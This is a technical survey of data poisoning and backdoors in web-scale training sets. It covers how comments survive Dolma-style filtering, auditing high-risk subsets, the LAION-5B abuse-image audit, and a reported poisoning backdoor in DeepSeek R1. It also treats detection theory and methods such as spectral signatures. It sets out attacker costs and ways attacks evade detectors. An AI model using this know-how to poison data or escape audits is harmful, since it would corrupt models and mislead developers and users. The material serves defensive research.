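A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The text is captured if it remains after software reduces the page to plain text, and kept if the page then passes the developer's filters. To measure how many pages are injectable, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for the code of known comment systems and found it on 3.4%. To test the other two steps, they replaced real comments in saved pages with planted questions and answers of about 38 words, then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used for Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live websites. The right-hand column below applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

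| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment is in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last row gives an inclusion rate of 0.13%. Comments get through because the filters score whole pages, and one short comment in fluent English hardly changes the score. Pages with their natural comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2% against 5.5%. When the researchers used a language model to repeatedly revise the planted comments to pass the filters, the comments' survival rate did not improve significantly.

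Graf and colleagues calculate that, at an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the finished collection would have to try about 190,000 crawled pages. If the attacker skipped pages without comment sections, about 4% of comments would survive, and roughly 6,300 comments would be enough. But the estimate assumes that the attacker can post on every page with a comment system. According to the study's breakdown by platform, only about 23% of such pages have forms that accept comments without an account, though the breakdown's page counts do not match those in the main text. If an attacker could use only those pages, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03%. Protection against bots, which may not be visible in a saved page, would reduce it further.

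Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, claims that one company or product was better than another survived rewriting in 65.3% of documents. A nonsense trigger word survived in 6.7%, and strings of random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting may therefore protect better against backdoors with artificial triggers than against ordinary false statements.

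Planting false statements seems to take more text, though. When planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's chosen option in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean data. After further training on clean instructions and answers, the gap shrank to 2.3 percentage points. In a collection of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is ten million tokens, or roughly 200,000 surviving comments.

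Advertisements did not provide a way to alter the collection because their text never reached the plain-text version of the page. Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that load advertisements. Of more than a million advertising slots on its pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and the researchers found no text advertisements. They then visited 10,000 of the pages with a browser that did run the scripts. Most of the slots filled, but 75.9% held their content in a frame that the browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all automatic topic links or stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. The study excluded sponsored articles, which a site owner approves and publishes as part of the page.

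### Criteria for a high-risk subset

These measurements suggest that an auditor who can examine only one million of a billion documents should choose them by who could alter the source, when it last changed, who supplied the labels and how much harm an error would do.

Auditors can find much of the evidence about who can alter a page in its web address and saved copy. They can mark wikis and other sites that anyone may edit, search pages for the code of comment systems as Graf and colleagues did, and look up whether a domain has changed owners since the dataset's compilers indexed it. Checking ownership takes one lookup per domain rather than one per image, and LAION-400M has about 73 images for each of its 5.6 million domains. These checks do not reveal hackers who broke into a site, or attackers who owned a respectable-looking site from the start.

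An auditor can find recent changes by comparing a page with an earlier copy. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages where new comments appear between one crawl and the next. Wikipedia's public edit history shows how old each passage was at the time of the snapshot, and text less than a day old is more suspect because moderators have had little time to remove it. Recency alone is too broad a criterion for images because it would select nearly half of LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues narrowed the selection greatly by also requiring a change of ownership. An attacker can avoid both tests by making a subtle edit early and waiting.

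The source of a label depends on the kind of data. In the LAION datasets, the captions came from the web pages that showed the images, so the original site controlled them, and a later buyer of the domain can't change them. When paid annotators supply the labels, the records should show who labelled what. The auditor can then calculate how often each annotator disagrees with others on the same examples and add the most unusual batches to the subset. But colluding annotators might agree with one another and so look reliable. In ordinary web text, the labels are part of the text, so anyone who can write on the page can also supply them.

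Potential harm depends on the subject, and medicine is an obvious priority. Alber and colleagues simulated an attack by putting false medical information into a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety service. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team did the work, told his medical centre, NYU Langone, that language models depend heavily on unverified training data.

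An auditor can estimate which topics are most exposed by sorting documents with keywords or a topic classifier. For each topic $t$, the exposed share is

$$E_t = \frac{\text{documents on } t \text{ from sources that outsiders can alter}}{\text{all documents on } t}$$

The total number of documents on a topic also matters. Suppose a collection has 400 documents about a rare disease, 240 of them (60%) on pages that outsiders can alter, and two million about diabetes, 300,000 of them (15%) on such pages. If somebody adds 250 false documents to each topic, the false documents make up 38% of those about the rare disease but only about 0.01% of those about diabetes. A subset that represented topics in proportion to their size would therefore leave out the documents where a few additions matter most.

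Each criterion removes documents, which may include altered ones. Suppose 3.4% of the billion documents have comment sections, which leaves 34 million. If 30% of those changed since the last crawl and 10% of the changed pages deal with high-harm subjects, the subset is about 1.02 million documents. If an attacker used new comments to spread false medical advice, all 250 altered documents would probably be in the subset. If the attacker wanted a backdoor and did not care about the subject of the page, only about 25 would be.

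The subset might also contain no poisoned documents. An attacker who knows the selection criteria could pay for sponsored articles on old, stable websites without comment sections. These would pass as the site owner's own text, and auditing the subset would miss them. An auditor can also check a random sample of the remaining documents. This would show whether the criteria miss some common problem, but the sample would probably not include any of 250 poisoned articles among a billion documents.

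### The search of LAION-5B for illegal images

One completed audit made such a selection from billions of real examples. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse on behalf of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies online abuse. The crawl had picked up this illegal material, and nothing suggests that anybody had put it there to change a model. But as in a search for poisoned data, he had to find a tiny number of harmful examples without looking through the whole collection.

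LAION had already used a classifier to score each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. Thiel concentrated on images with high scores and compared them with known illegal images, using cryptographic hashes and a perceptual hash called PhotoDNA. He also searched for the nearest neighbours of matching images (the images with the most similar embeddings) to find illegal material that wasn't already known. Outside organisations then checked the candidates. These included the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose Project Arachnid system detects known abuse images on the web.

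The audit found 3,226 suspected images, and outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them (31%), according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The unconfirmed images were not necessarily false alarms. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, just before Stanford published the findings.

In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. LAION had obtained about 16.2 million hashes of known illegal material from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and another 3,114 from Thiel. It compared these with the hashes it had computed in 2023 to stop poisoning, in response to Carlini and colleagues, and so identified illegal images without opening them.

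| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Image links in the original LAION-5B | about 5.8 billion |
| Suspected images in Thiel's audit | 3,226 |
| Images that outside parties confirmed | 1,008 |
| Links that matched the hash lists in 2024 | 2,236 |
| Links left out of the "research" release | about 65 million |
| Links left out of the stricter "research-safe" release | about 176 million |

The charities' lists produced 1,129 and 18 matches, and Thiel's produced 1,714. These add up to 2,861, so the total of 2,236 presumably reflects overlap between the lists. If so, 522 of the links matched the charities' lists but not Thiel's. LAION thinks about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were probably dead by the time of his audit, and he could not have downloaded images from those, so the 522 missing links do not necessarily mean his selection was poor.

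LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to suspected abuse images known to its partners. It goes too far when it argues that the figure also refutes estimates of many thousands. Its partners' lists contain only known images, and the hashes LAION used match only exact copies, so the count would miss new images and resized copies of known ones. Thiel's methods could find both, which may be one reason he had more suspected images than LAION had matches.

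To remove unknown material, LAION used the classifier again. For the "research" release, it dropped images that scored above 0.95 if their text also contained suspicious keywords. LAION said it chose 0.95 because nearly all the known matches scored above 0.99 and none scored below 0.95. But in its log of the investigation, it recorded 92 samples from Thiel with scores below 0.95. If those were also illegal images, an audit limited to scores above 0.95 would have missed them. The release left out about 29,000 links for each one that matched a list. LAION could discard that many because it still had 5.5 billion, but a developer with a small medical collection could not.

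The Canadian Centre for Child Protection carried out a similar audit in 2025 on NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that image matching and manual review found nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. That is about one image in 1,000, compared with one known link in 2.6 million for LAION-5B. The dataset had been available on one website since June 2019, and the centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The centre reviewed 50 of these projects more closely and found that 13 had used the images themselves. The audit did not search for material that was new to the centre.

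Both audits relied on lists of known images and on organisations that could confirm a match. An auditor looking for poisoning rarely has either. A list of poisoned documents would exist only if someone had already discovered the attack, and an altered document may look ordinary to an outside expert.

### A reported backdoor in DeepSeek R1

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Banerjee and Aarne describe one from 2025. They write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public GitHub repositories and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. According to them, users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. They present this as established fact, but their only source is a post that Pliny, who claims to have carried out the attack, wrote with Figueroa.

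The claim is plausible because developers do train on public code, and other researchers have planted backdoors with small numbers of documents. But other things could also cause a model to drop its restrictions after reading an unusual phrase. The phrase might work as an ordinary jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safety training without any tampering with the training data. If the model can search the web, it might also find the planted text during the conversation.

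To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to show that the planted text was in R1's training data. They could then test, with web search off, whether the exact phrase worked much better than similar phrases nobody had planted. Ideally, they would also run the phrase on a version of the model trained without the repositories. DeepSeek could do all of this with its own records, while outsiders could only compare the phrases. Until someone reports such tests, the case is better treated as an unconfirmed claim than as the first known poisoning of a major language model.

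## What can be proved about finding a few altered examples

In the earlier example, a developer has a billion documents, somebody has altered 250 of them, and an auditor has picked out a high-risk subset of one million. Elementary probability is enough to work out how much the subset can help. Harder theorems establish when any auditor must either assume something about the attack or have some trusted data.

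### Reading a random sample

Suppose the auditor reads documents at random and always recognises an altered one. If altered documents make up a share $p$ of the collection, each reading misses them with probability $1-p$. All $n$ readings miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is about $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. To bring this down to a tolerable risk $\delta$, the auditor needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

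readings. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered document, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the numerator is about 3. In the whole collection $p$ is 250 in a billion, so the auditor must read about 12 million documents. If all 250 are in the subset, about 12,000 readings are enough. Similar arithmetic limits tests of a finished model. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats the search for a rare trigger, by trying inputs on the model, as a problem of this kind.

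The thousandfold saving depends on the selection. Suppose the subset contains all 250 altered documents with probability $q$ and otherwise contains none. The chance of finding one is then

$$q\left(1-(1-p)^n\right) \leq q$$

If $q$ is 60%, the chance of success after reading 12,000 documents is 57%. Reading the other 988,000 raises it only to 60%, so the auditor would do better to spend that time on the selection.

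Real auditors also fail to recognise some altered documents. An auditor who recognises one in five of them needs five times as many readings, or 60,000 in the subset. No sample is large enough to reveal a clean-label attack that looks ordinary to every reader.

Finding no altered documents is weak evidence that there are none. An auditor who reads 12,000 documents from the whole billion without finding an altered one can be 95% confident that less than 0.025% of the collection is altered, but that could still be almost 250,000 documents.

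### False flags

Software can check every document, but its mistakes add up. Suppose a check has 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, which is far better than the ranking by Turner and colleagues.

| | Whole collection | High-risk subset |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Altered documents flagged | about 248 | about 248 |
| Ordinary documents flagged | about 1 million | about 1,000 |
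| Precision | 0.025% | 20% |

At one minute per flag, a reader would need about 21 hours for the subset and more than eight working years for the whole collection. The check is equally accurate in both columns. Only the share of altered documents differs, as the formula for precision shows, with $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in four million for half of the flags on the whole collection to be right.

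Running a second check on the flagged documents helps if the two checks' errors are unrelated. A second check with the same error rates would then reduce the million false flags to 1,000 and keep 245 of the altered documents. But both checks may well flag the same garbled product listing, so the real gain is probably smaller.

The number of flags could also reveal an attack. In a clean subset, the check would raise about 1,000 false flags, give or take 32, so another 248 would stand out. On the whole collection, the count varies by about 1,000 by chance, which would hide the extra 248. Even in the subset, the auditor must know the check's false-positive rate on clean data precisely, because a rate of 0.125% would produce the same total without any attack. Many developers don't report that rate. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as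 an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that the published results for almost all defences cover only models with backdoors and omit the false-positive rate on clean ones.

### Separating a small cluster

Auditors who look for statistical traces hope that the altered examples lie apart from the rest. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proved that a simple method works if the two groups are far enough apart. The method takes the embeddings of all examples with the same label, finds the direction in which they vary most, and flags the examples furthest out along that direction.

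Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the mean embeddings of the ordinary and altered examples, $\varepsilon$ the altered share, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

When this condition holds, there is a cut-off along the direction of greatest variance such that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the ordinary examples lie beyond it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the altered examples fall short of it.

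The proof has two steps. First, mixing the groups adds variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2$ along the line between their means. If this is several times the variance within the groups, the most variable direction must point roughly along that line. The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which states that at most $1/k^2$ of any group lies more than $k$ standard deviations from its mean. For this fraction to be below $\varepsilon$, $k$ must be more than $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so a rarer group must lie further from the other group.

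Taking square roots gives the required distance in standard deviations:

| Altered examples | Share | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 250 in a class of 5,000 images | 5% | 11 |
| 250 in one million documents | 0.025% | 155 |
| 250 in one billion documents | 0.000025% | 4,900 |

The 5% row matches one of the settings that Tran and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when the distance is below 4,900 standard deviations. Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, and the researchers call their constants somewhat arbitrary. If the embeddings were bell-shaped and the auditor already knew the right direction, a distance of about 7.4 standard deviations would be enough to flag 99% of the altered documents along with only about 250 ordinary ones, even in the full billion documents.

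Finding the direction is harder. The cluster described earlier, ten standard deviations from ordinary documents, adds only about 2.5% to the subset's variance along the direction that separates the two groups. If ordinary documents vary 3% more in some other direction, perhaps from formal to informal writing, the method will rank documents by formality instead. An auditor with trusted clean documents could first measure this ordinary variation, then look for directions in which the subset varies more than expected.

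The condition also describes whole distributions, but an auditor has a finite set of examples. For a finite set, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with a 10 and require the number of altered examples to exceed a constant times $d \log n$, where $d$ is the length of the embedding and $n$ is the number of examples. They don't specify the constant, but with embeddings of 1,000 numbers and a million documents, $d \log n$ is about 14,000, so 250 altered documents are probably too few for the guarantee at any distance between the two groups. Attackers can also reduce that distance. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the two groups hardly separated, and the method found no altered images in most pairs of classes.

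### Limits on the damage

A defender need not find every altered example if the ones that remain can do little harm. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated such limits for a defender who removes outliers and trains on the rest. An attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ examples to $n$ clean ones, and the defender keeps only those in an allowed region $F$. For any model parameters $\theta$, the researchers calculate

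$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}} L(x,y,\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} L(x,y,\theta)$$

The smallest value of $U$ is an approximate upper limit on the trained model's average loss, whatever the attacker adds.

Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean data can't exceed the combined loss on the clean and surviving altered data, which training minimises. Letting the attacker see the model before choosing the examples can only help the attacker, so the result is still a valid upper limit. This limit is easy to calculate because the best attack on a fixed model repeats the single worst example in $F$. An algorithm then searches for the $\theta$ with the lowest limit. The examples it finds along the way form a possible attack, which shows how close the limit is to the true worst case.

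The proof assumes that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that removing outliers does not change the clean data much. The experiments used simple two-class classifiers, for which training reliably finds the minimum loss, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

Trusted data made a large difference on a task of telling handwritten ones from sevens. When the defender knew the true centre of each class and removed examples too far from it, the defender could certify an error of at most 7%, even if the attacker added poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean set. When the defender estimated the centres from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size moved them and raised the error to 40%. With 5% poison or less, the defender could still certify a limit on the error without trusted centres. But even true centres gave little protection on film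 reviews, where 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Text has many irrelevant features, which leave room for harmful examples inside the allowed region.

These limits apply to average performance, so they offer little protection against backdoors. In the running example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.00000025. Even if the worst allowed document had a loss of 20, the second term of $U$ would be only 0.000005. The certificate would be excellent even if the backdoor worked every time, because the test data contain no triggers.

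*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) explains why average performance reveals so little. It proves that if the loss is smooth and training on clean data reaches a proper minimum, a small altered share $\varepsilon$ raises the clean loss roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The altered examples move the best parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it rises only with the square of that distance. For 250 altered documents in a billion, $\varepsilon^2$ is about $6 \times 10^{-14}$.

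In their own language models, the damage instead grew as a non-integer power of the altered share. They attribute this to data in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. In a simplified model of such data, which they solved, the exponent depends on how common extreme examples are and how much data there is. In one case the exponent is 1/2, which would give damage of about 0.0005 times a constant. That is far more than the smooth theory predicts, but ordinary differences between training runs could still hide it.

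The harm to a chosen input can grow much faster than the average harm. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) constructs a problem with $d$ unknowns in which an attacker who controls a share $\eta$ of the data can cause an extra error of at least $\sqrt{d\eta}/16$. With 1,000 unknowns and 250 altered examples in a billion, that lower bound is about 0.1%. The result applies to a worst-case problem, so real attacks could do less harm.

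Some certificates do cover chosen inputs, including inputs with triggers. Levine and Feizi split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. An altered document affects only the part that contains it, so 250 altered documents can change at most 250 votes. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If the lead exceeds 500 votes, the attack can't have changed the result, and the defender knows this without having to find any of the altered documents.

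A lead of that size takes at least 501 models, each trained on about two million of the billion documents. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) write in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that such methods considerably reduce accuracy and can certify predictions only against very small numbers of altered examples. Accuracy falls because many useful patterns are rare, and most of the models are trained on too few examples of them.

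For label-only attacks, an auditor can try to calculate the smallest number of label changes that would make the model misclassify a chosen input. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that calculating this number exactly is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The paper's program instead calculates upper and lower limits, efficiently for many public datasets. A low upper limit would show that a few wrong labels are enough to change the result, but not that anybody has inserted them.

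### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

An attacker can use a trigger that already occurs in ordinary data. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify pictures from other classes as cats when the researchers added a hat. In another example, they changed no training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could still make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball" because of how the photographs in that class look.

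Khaddaj and colleagues use such examples to argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. NIST reports the same limit. Suppose an honest photographer and an attacker could both have produced the same collection of cats in hats. A program that examines only the collection must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Khaddaj and colleagues don't present this as a formal theorem, but *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves a similar result for control systems, which use recorded measurements to steer a machine or process. It shows that any detector that accepts some clean dataset must also accept some poisoned one, even when the attacker is known to be able to corrupt only a few measurement channels.

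Defences therefore work by ruling out some explanations in advance. The table lists the assumptions that Khaddaj and colleagues identify in existing ones.

| Assumption | What it allows | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Altered examples lie apart from ordinary ones in a model's embeddings | Searching for outliers | The attacker designs examples that blend in |
| The trigger has a limited size or a certain shape | Searching for such patterns | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
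| Altered examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | Removing examples that don't help | The attacker uses correct labels |
| Useful features are more common than altered examples | Certifying predictions | Useful features are rare |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average score on examples with some feature when the training set contains $k$ other examples with it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

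$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A successful backdoor must be strong at some $k$, because the trigger has little effect when the model is trained on no altered examples and a large effect when it is trained on all of them. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

The researchers also assume that a linear formula can predict how the model's output depends on which examples are in the training set. They prove that if this formula is accurate enough and the trigger is stronger than every equally common feature by a sufficient margin, the altered examples are the only solution to a certain optimisation problem. Solving that problem exactly requires knowing how many examples were altered and is too slow in practice, so they use an approximate search.

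The assumption can fail when an attacker alters too many examples. In one experiment with 5% of the labels and images altered, the trigger already worked fully in models trained on half the data, so its measured strength was close to zero. The strength scores separated altered from ordinary examples with an AUROC of only 0.61. Training the models on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. Every clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so the method can rank suspicious examples but can't establish that an attack took place.

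### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues turn the question into a game. A fair coin flip determines whether a dataset of $N$ examples is clean or poisoned. In a clean dataset, every example comes from a distribution $P_0$. In a poisoned dataset, each example comes from another distribution $P_b$ with probability $\gamma$. The detector must identify which kind of dataset it has, and guessing gives an error rate of 1/2.

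They first give the detector complete knowledge of both distributions. Its error rate is then at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The formula holds because each altered example can add at most TV to the difference between a clean and a poisoned dataset, and $\gamma N$ is the expected number of altered examples. If that number is 250 and TV is 0.001, even a detector built with full knowledge of the attack is wrong at least 37.5% of the time.

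In a large collection, the true error can be far above this minimum. If the altered documents are indistinguishable from recipes, which make up one in 1,000 ordinary documents, the distance is 0.999 and the formula gives no useful limit. But 250 extra recipes among a million ordinary ones are as hard to notice as 250 extra flags, and the best possible detector is wrong about 45% of the time. The excess would be obvious in the subset, though the auditor still couldn't tell which recipes were altered.

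A real auditor doesn't know $P_b$, so Pichler and colleagues ask whether one detector can work against every attack whose distribution is far from $P_0$. They prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, any detector will do no better than guessing against some such attack, even if the auditor knows the clean distribution exactly.

The proof uses a hypothetical attacker who secretly draws a very long list of ordinary examples and uses only examples from that list. The list covers a tiny part of all possible examples, so its distribution is far from $P_0$. But if the list is long enough, the poisoned dataset will almost certainly repeat no entry, and to someone without the list it looks exactly like a clean dataset. When the number of possible examples is finite, the detector needs enough data for repeats to appear, as in the birthday problem. The researchers calculate that a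 universal detector with an error rate of at most 10% would need more than $10^{3697}$ CIFAR-10-sized images.

This proof leaves open whether some detector could catch every effective attack. The examples on the secret list are ordinary, so training on them would plant no backdoor, and a defender cares only about attacks that work. The researchers do show that a working attack can evade a particular test. In a small simulation with 150 data points, an attacker who knew which statistic the detector checked altered about half of the points without changing that statistic's distribution. The altered data changed the classifier's decisions, and the test did not detect the attack.

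Detection becomes possible when there are few possible examples, because the auditor can compare how often each one occurs with its known frequency. If $K$ is the number of possibilities and the altered examples don't overlap with ordinary ones, the researchers guarantee an error rate of about

$$2K \exp\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2}{K^2}\right)$$

or less. With 5,000 examples, 5% of them altered, and only two possible values, this is below 1%. With ten possible values it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. Web documents have astronomically many possible values, so an auditor would have to reduce them to a few categories, which an attacker might be able to imitate.

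Trusted clean examples help when the auditor can also narrow down the possible attacks. Without that, the impossibility result holds however many clean examples the auditor has. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the remaining possibilities are learnable, enough clean examples allow a detector to do almost as well as one that knows both distributions. "Learnable" here means that a single procedure approaches the best possible performance on all of these possibilities as it receives more clean data.

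### Recovering the trigger rule

An auditor who has already found some altered examples is in a much better position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if information about a trigger rule enters training only through the labels, an attacker cannot use a rule so complicated that nobody else could work it out.

The attacker's training procedure turns labelled examples into a model that responds to triggers and ignores other inputs. A defender with equally many such examples can run the same procedure and use the model to recognise triggers, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from those examples. If the original backdoor misses at most 5% of triggers and responds to at most 1% of other inputs, a successful copy misclassifies at most 5% of inputs.

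Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule depended on a standard hard problem from cryptography, both stayed at chance level.

The result assumes that the defender has examples correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. An auditor who has found none of the 250 documents does not have these examples. The proof also does not cover attacks in which the inputs, as well as the labels, carry information about the rule, such as inputs optimised to plant the backdoor. A reconstructed rule with a 0.1% false-positive rate would still flag about a million ordinary documents in the full collection.

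A developer who controls the training process can plant a backdoor without altering the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can do this by manipulating the random numbers used in training, even if an outsider verifies that the training followed the prescribed procedure. Even a perfect audit of the training data would miss this backdoor.

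## Experiments that look for statistical traces in learned features

Searches for statistical traces depend on altered examples being separate from the rest of their class in a model's embeddings. The separation condition for spectral signatures gives a distance at which such a search is guaranteed to work. Experiments show how often real attacks produce enough separation and what happens when they don't.

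### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues has six steps:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any altered examples.
2. Take all the examples with one label, compute their embeddings and subtract the average embedding from each.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these centred embeddings vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared position along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. If the auditor believes that at most $m$ examples are altered, remove $1.5m$.
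6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new model on what is left.

With $z_i$ for the embedding of example $i$ and $\bar{z}$ for the average of its class, the score is

$$\tau_i = \left((z_i - \bar{z}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

Suppose a class has eight ordinary examples and two altered ones, and each embedding has only two numbers. The average of all ten embeddings is (2, 0).

| Examples | Embedding | After centring | Score |
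|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary | (1, 2) and (1, −2) | (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) | 1 |
| Two ordinary | (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) | (−3, 2) and (−3, −2) | 9 |
| Two ordinary | (0, 3) and (0, −3) | (−2, 3) and (−2, −3) | 4 |
| One ordinary | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| One ordinary | (−2, 0) | (−4, 0) | 16 |
| Two altered | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | (8, 1) and (8, −1) | 64 |

After centring, the squared horizontal values sum to 172 and the squared vertical values to 36, so the direction of greatest variance is horizontal. Without the altered examples it would have been vertical, because the sums for the ordinary examples are 12 horizontally and 34 vertically. An auditor who allows for two altered examples removes the three examples with the highest scores, which are the two altered ones and one ordinary one.

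If one altered example at (4, 0) replaces the previous two, it is still further to the right than any ordinary example, but the horizontal squares add up to only about 26. The method therefore uses the vertical direction and gives the altered example a score of 0, so the auditor would remove two ordinary examples and keep the altered one.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10. They took images from one class, marked each with a coloured pixel, an X or an L, and added them to another class under the wrong label. With 250 such images in the training set, the model put about 90% of marked test images in the attacker's class. When they added marked planes to the bird class, the embeddings' leading singular value, which measures variation in the most variable direction, rose by 35%, while the second rose by 8%. After they removed the images the method flagged and retrained the network,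 the misclassification rate for marked images was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

This result required the trained model's embeddings. The same search on raw pixels failed because images within a class already differ too much from each other. Measuring only the length of each embedding also left a large overlap between altered and ordinary images.

The auditor needs an upper limit on the number of altered examples but does not need to know which class contains them. The drawback is that every class loses examples. With a limit of 250, the auditor removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of those are ordinary.

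Researchers still use the method, including on data other than images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on computer code. Every attack in the study succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Activation clustering, SPECTRE and SCAn

Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the k-means algorithm to divide the embeddings of each class into two clusters. K-means starts with two provisional centres. It assigns each example to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. In the two-dimensional example, it would put the two altered examples in one cluster and the eight ordinary ones in the other.

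K-means also splits a clean class into two clusters, so the auditor needs a second rule to decide whether a cluster is suspicious. The usual signs are one cluster being much smaller than the other or an unusually wide gap between them.

Rare poison causes a more basic problem, which a short calculation shows. K-means looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances between the examples and their cluster centres. Cutting a bell-shaped cloud of ordinary examples in half removes $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, of the variance in one direction. Separating a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples that lies $d$ standard deviations away removes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$. The altered group therefore gets its own cluster only if, roughly,

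$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2 > \frac{2}{\pi}$$

If ordinary examples vary equally in every direction, k-means can separate a group that makes up 5% of a class only if the group is at least about 3.7 standard deviations from the ordinary examples. For 250 documents in a subset of one million, the required distance is about 50 standard deviations. The earlier cluster is only ten standard deviations away, so k-means would split the ordinary documents instead.

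SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, deals with the problem of the altered example at (4, 0), where ordinary variation in one direction hid an outlier in another. The auditor first rescales the embeddings so that ordinary examples vary equally in all directions:

$$\tilde{z} = \hat{\Sigma}^{-1/2}(z - \hat{\mu})$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\Sigma}$ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the ordinary examples. In the two-dimensional case, the auditor divides the horizontal and vertical values by the ordinary examples' standard deviations, 1.2 and 2.1 respectively. The altered example is then 3.3 units from the centre, and no ordinary example is more than 1.6 units away.

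The auditor doesn't know which examples are ordinary. A covariance calculated from all of them would include the altered ones, and rescaling with it would shrink the difference the auditor wants to find. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimation, which limits how far a small share of extreme points can move the result. It then scores the rescaled examples using several directions and removes those with the highest scores. Both the estimation and the removal depend on an assumed number of altered examples.

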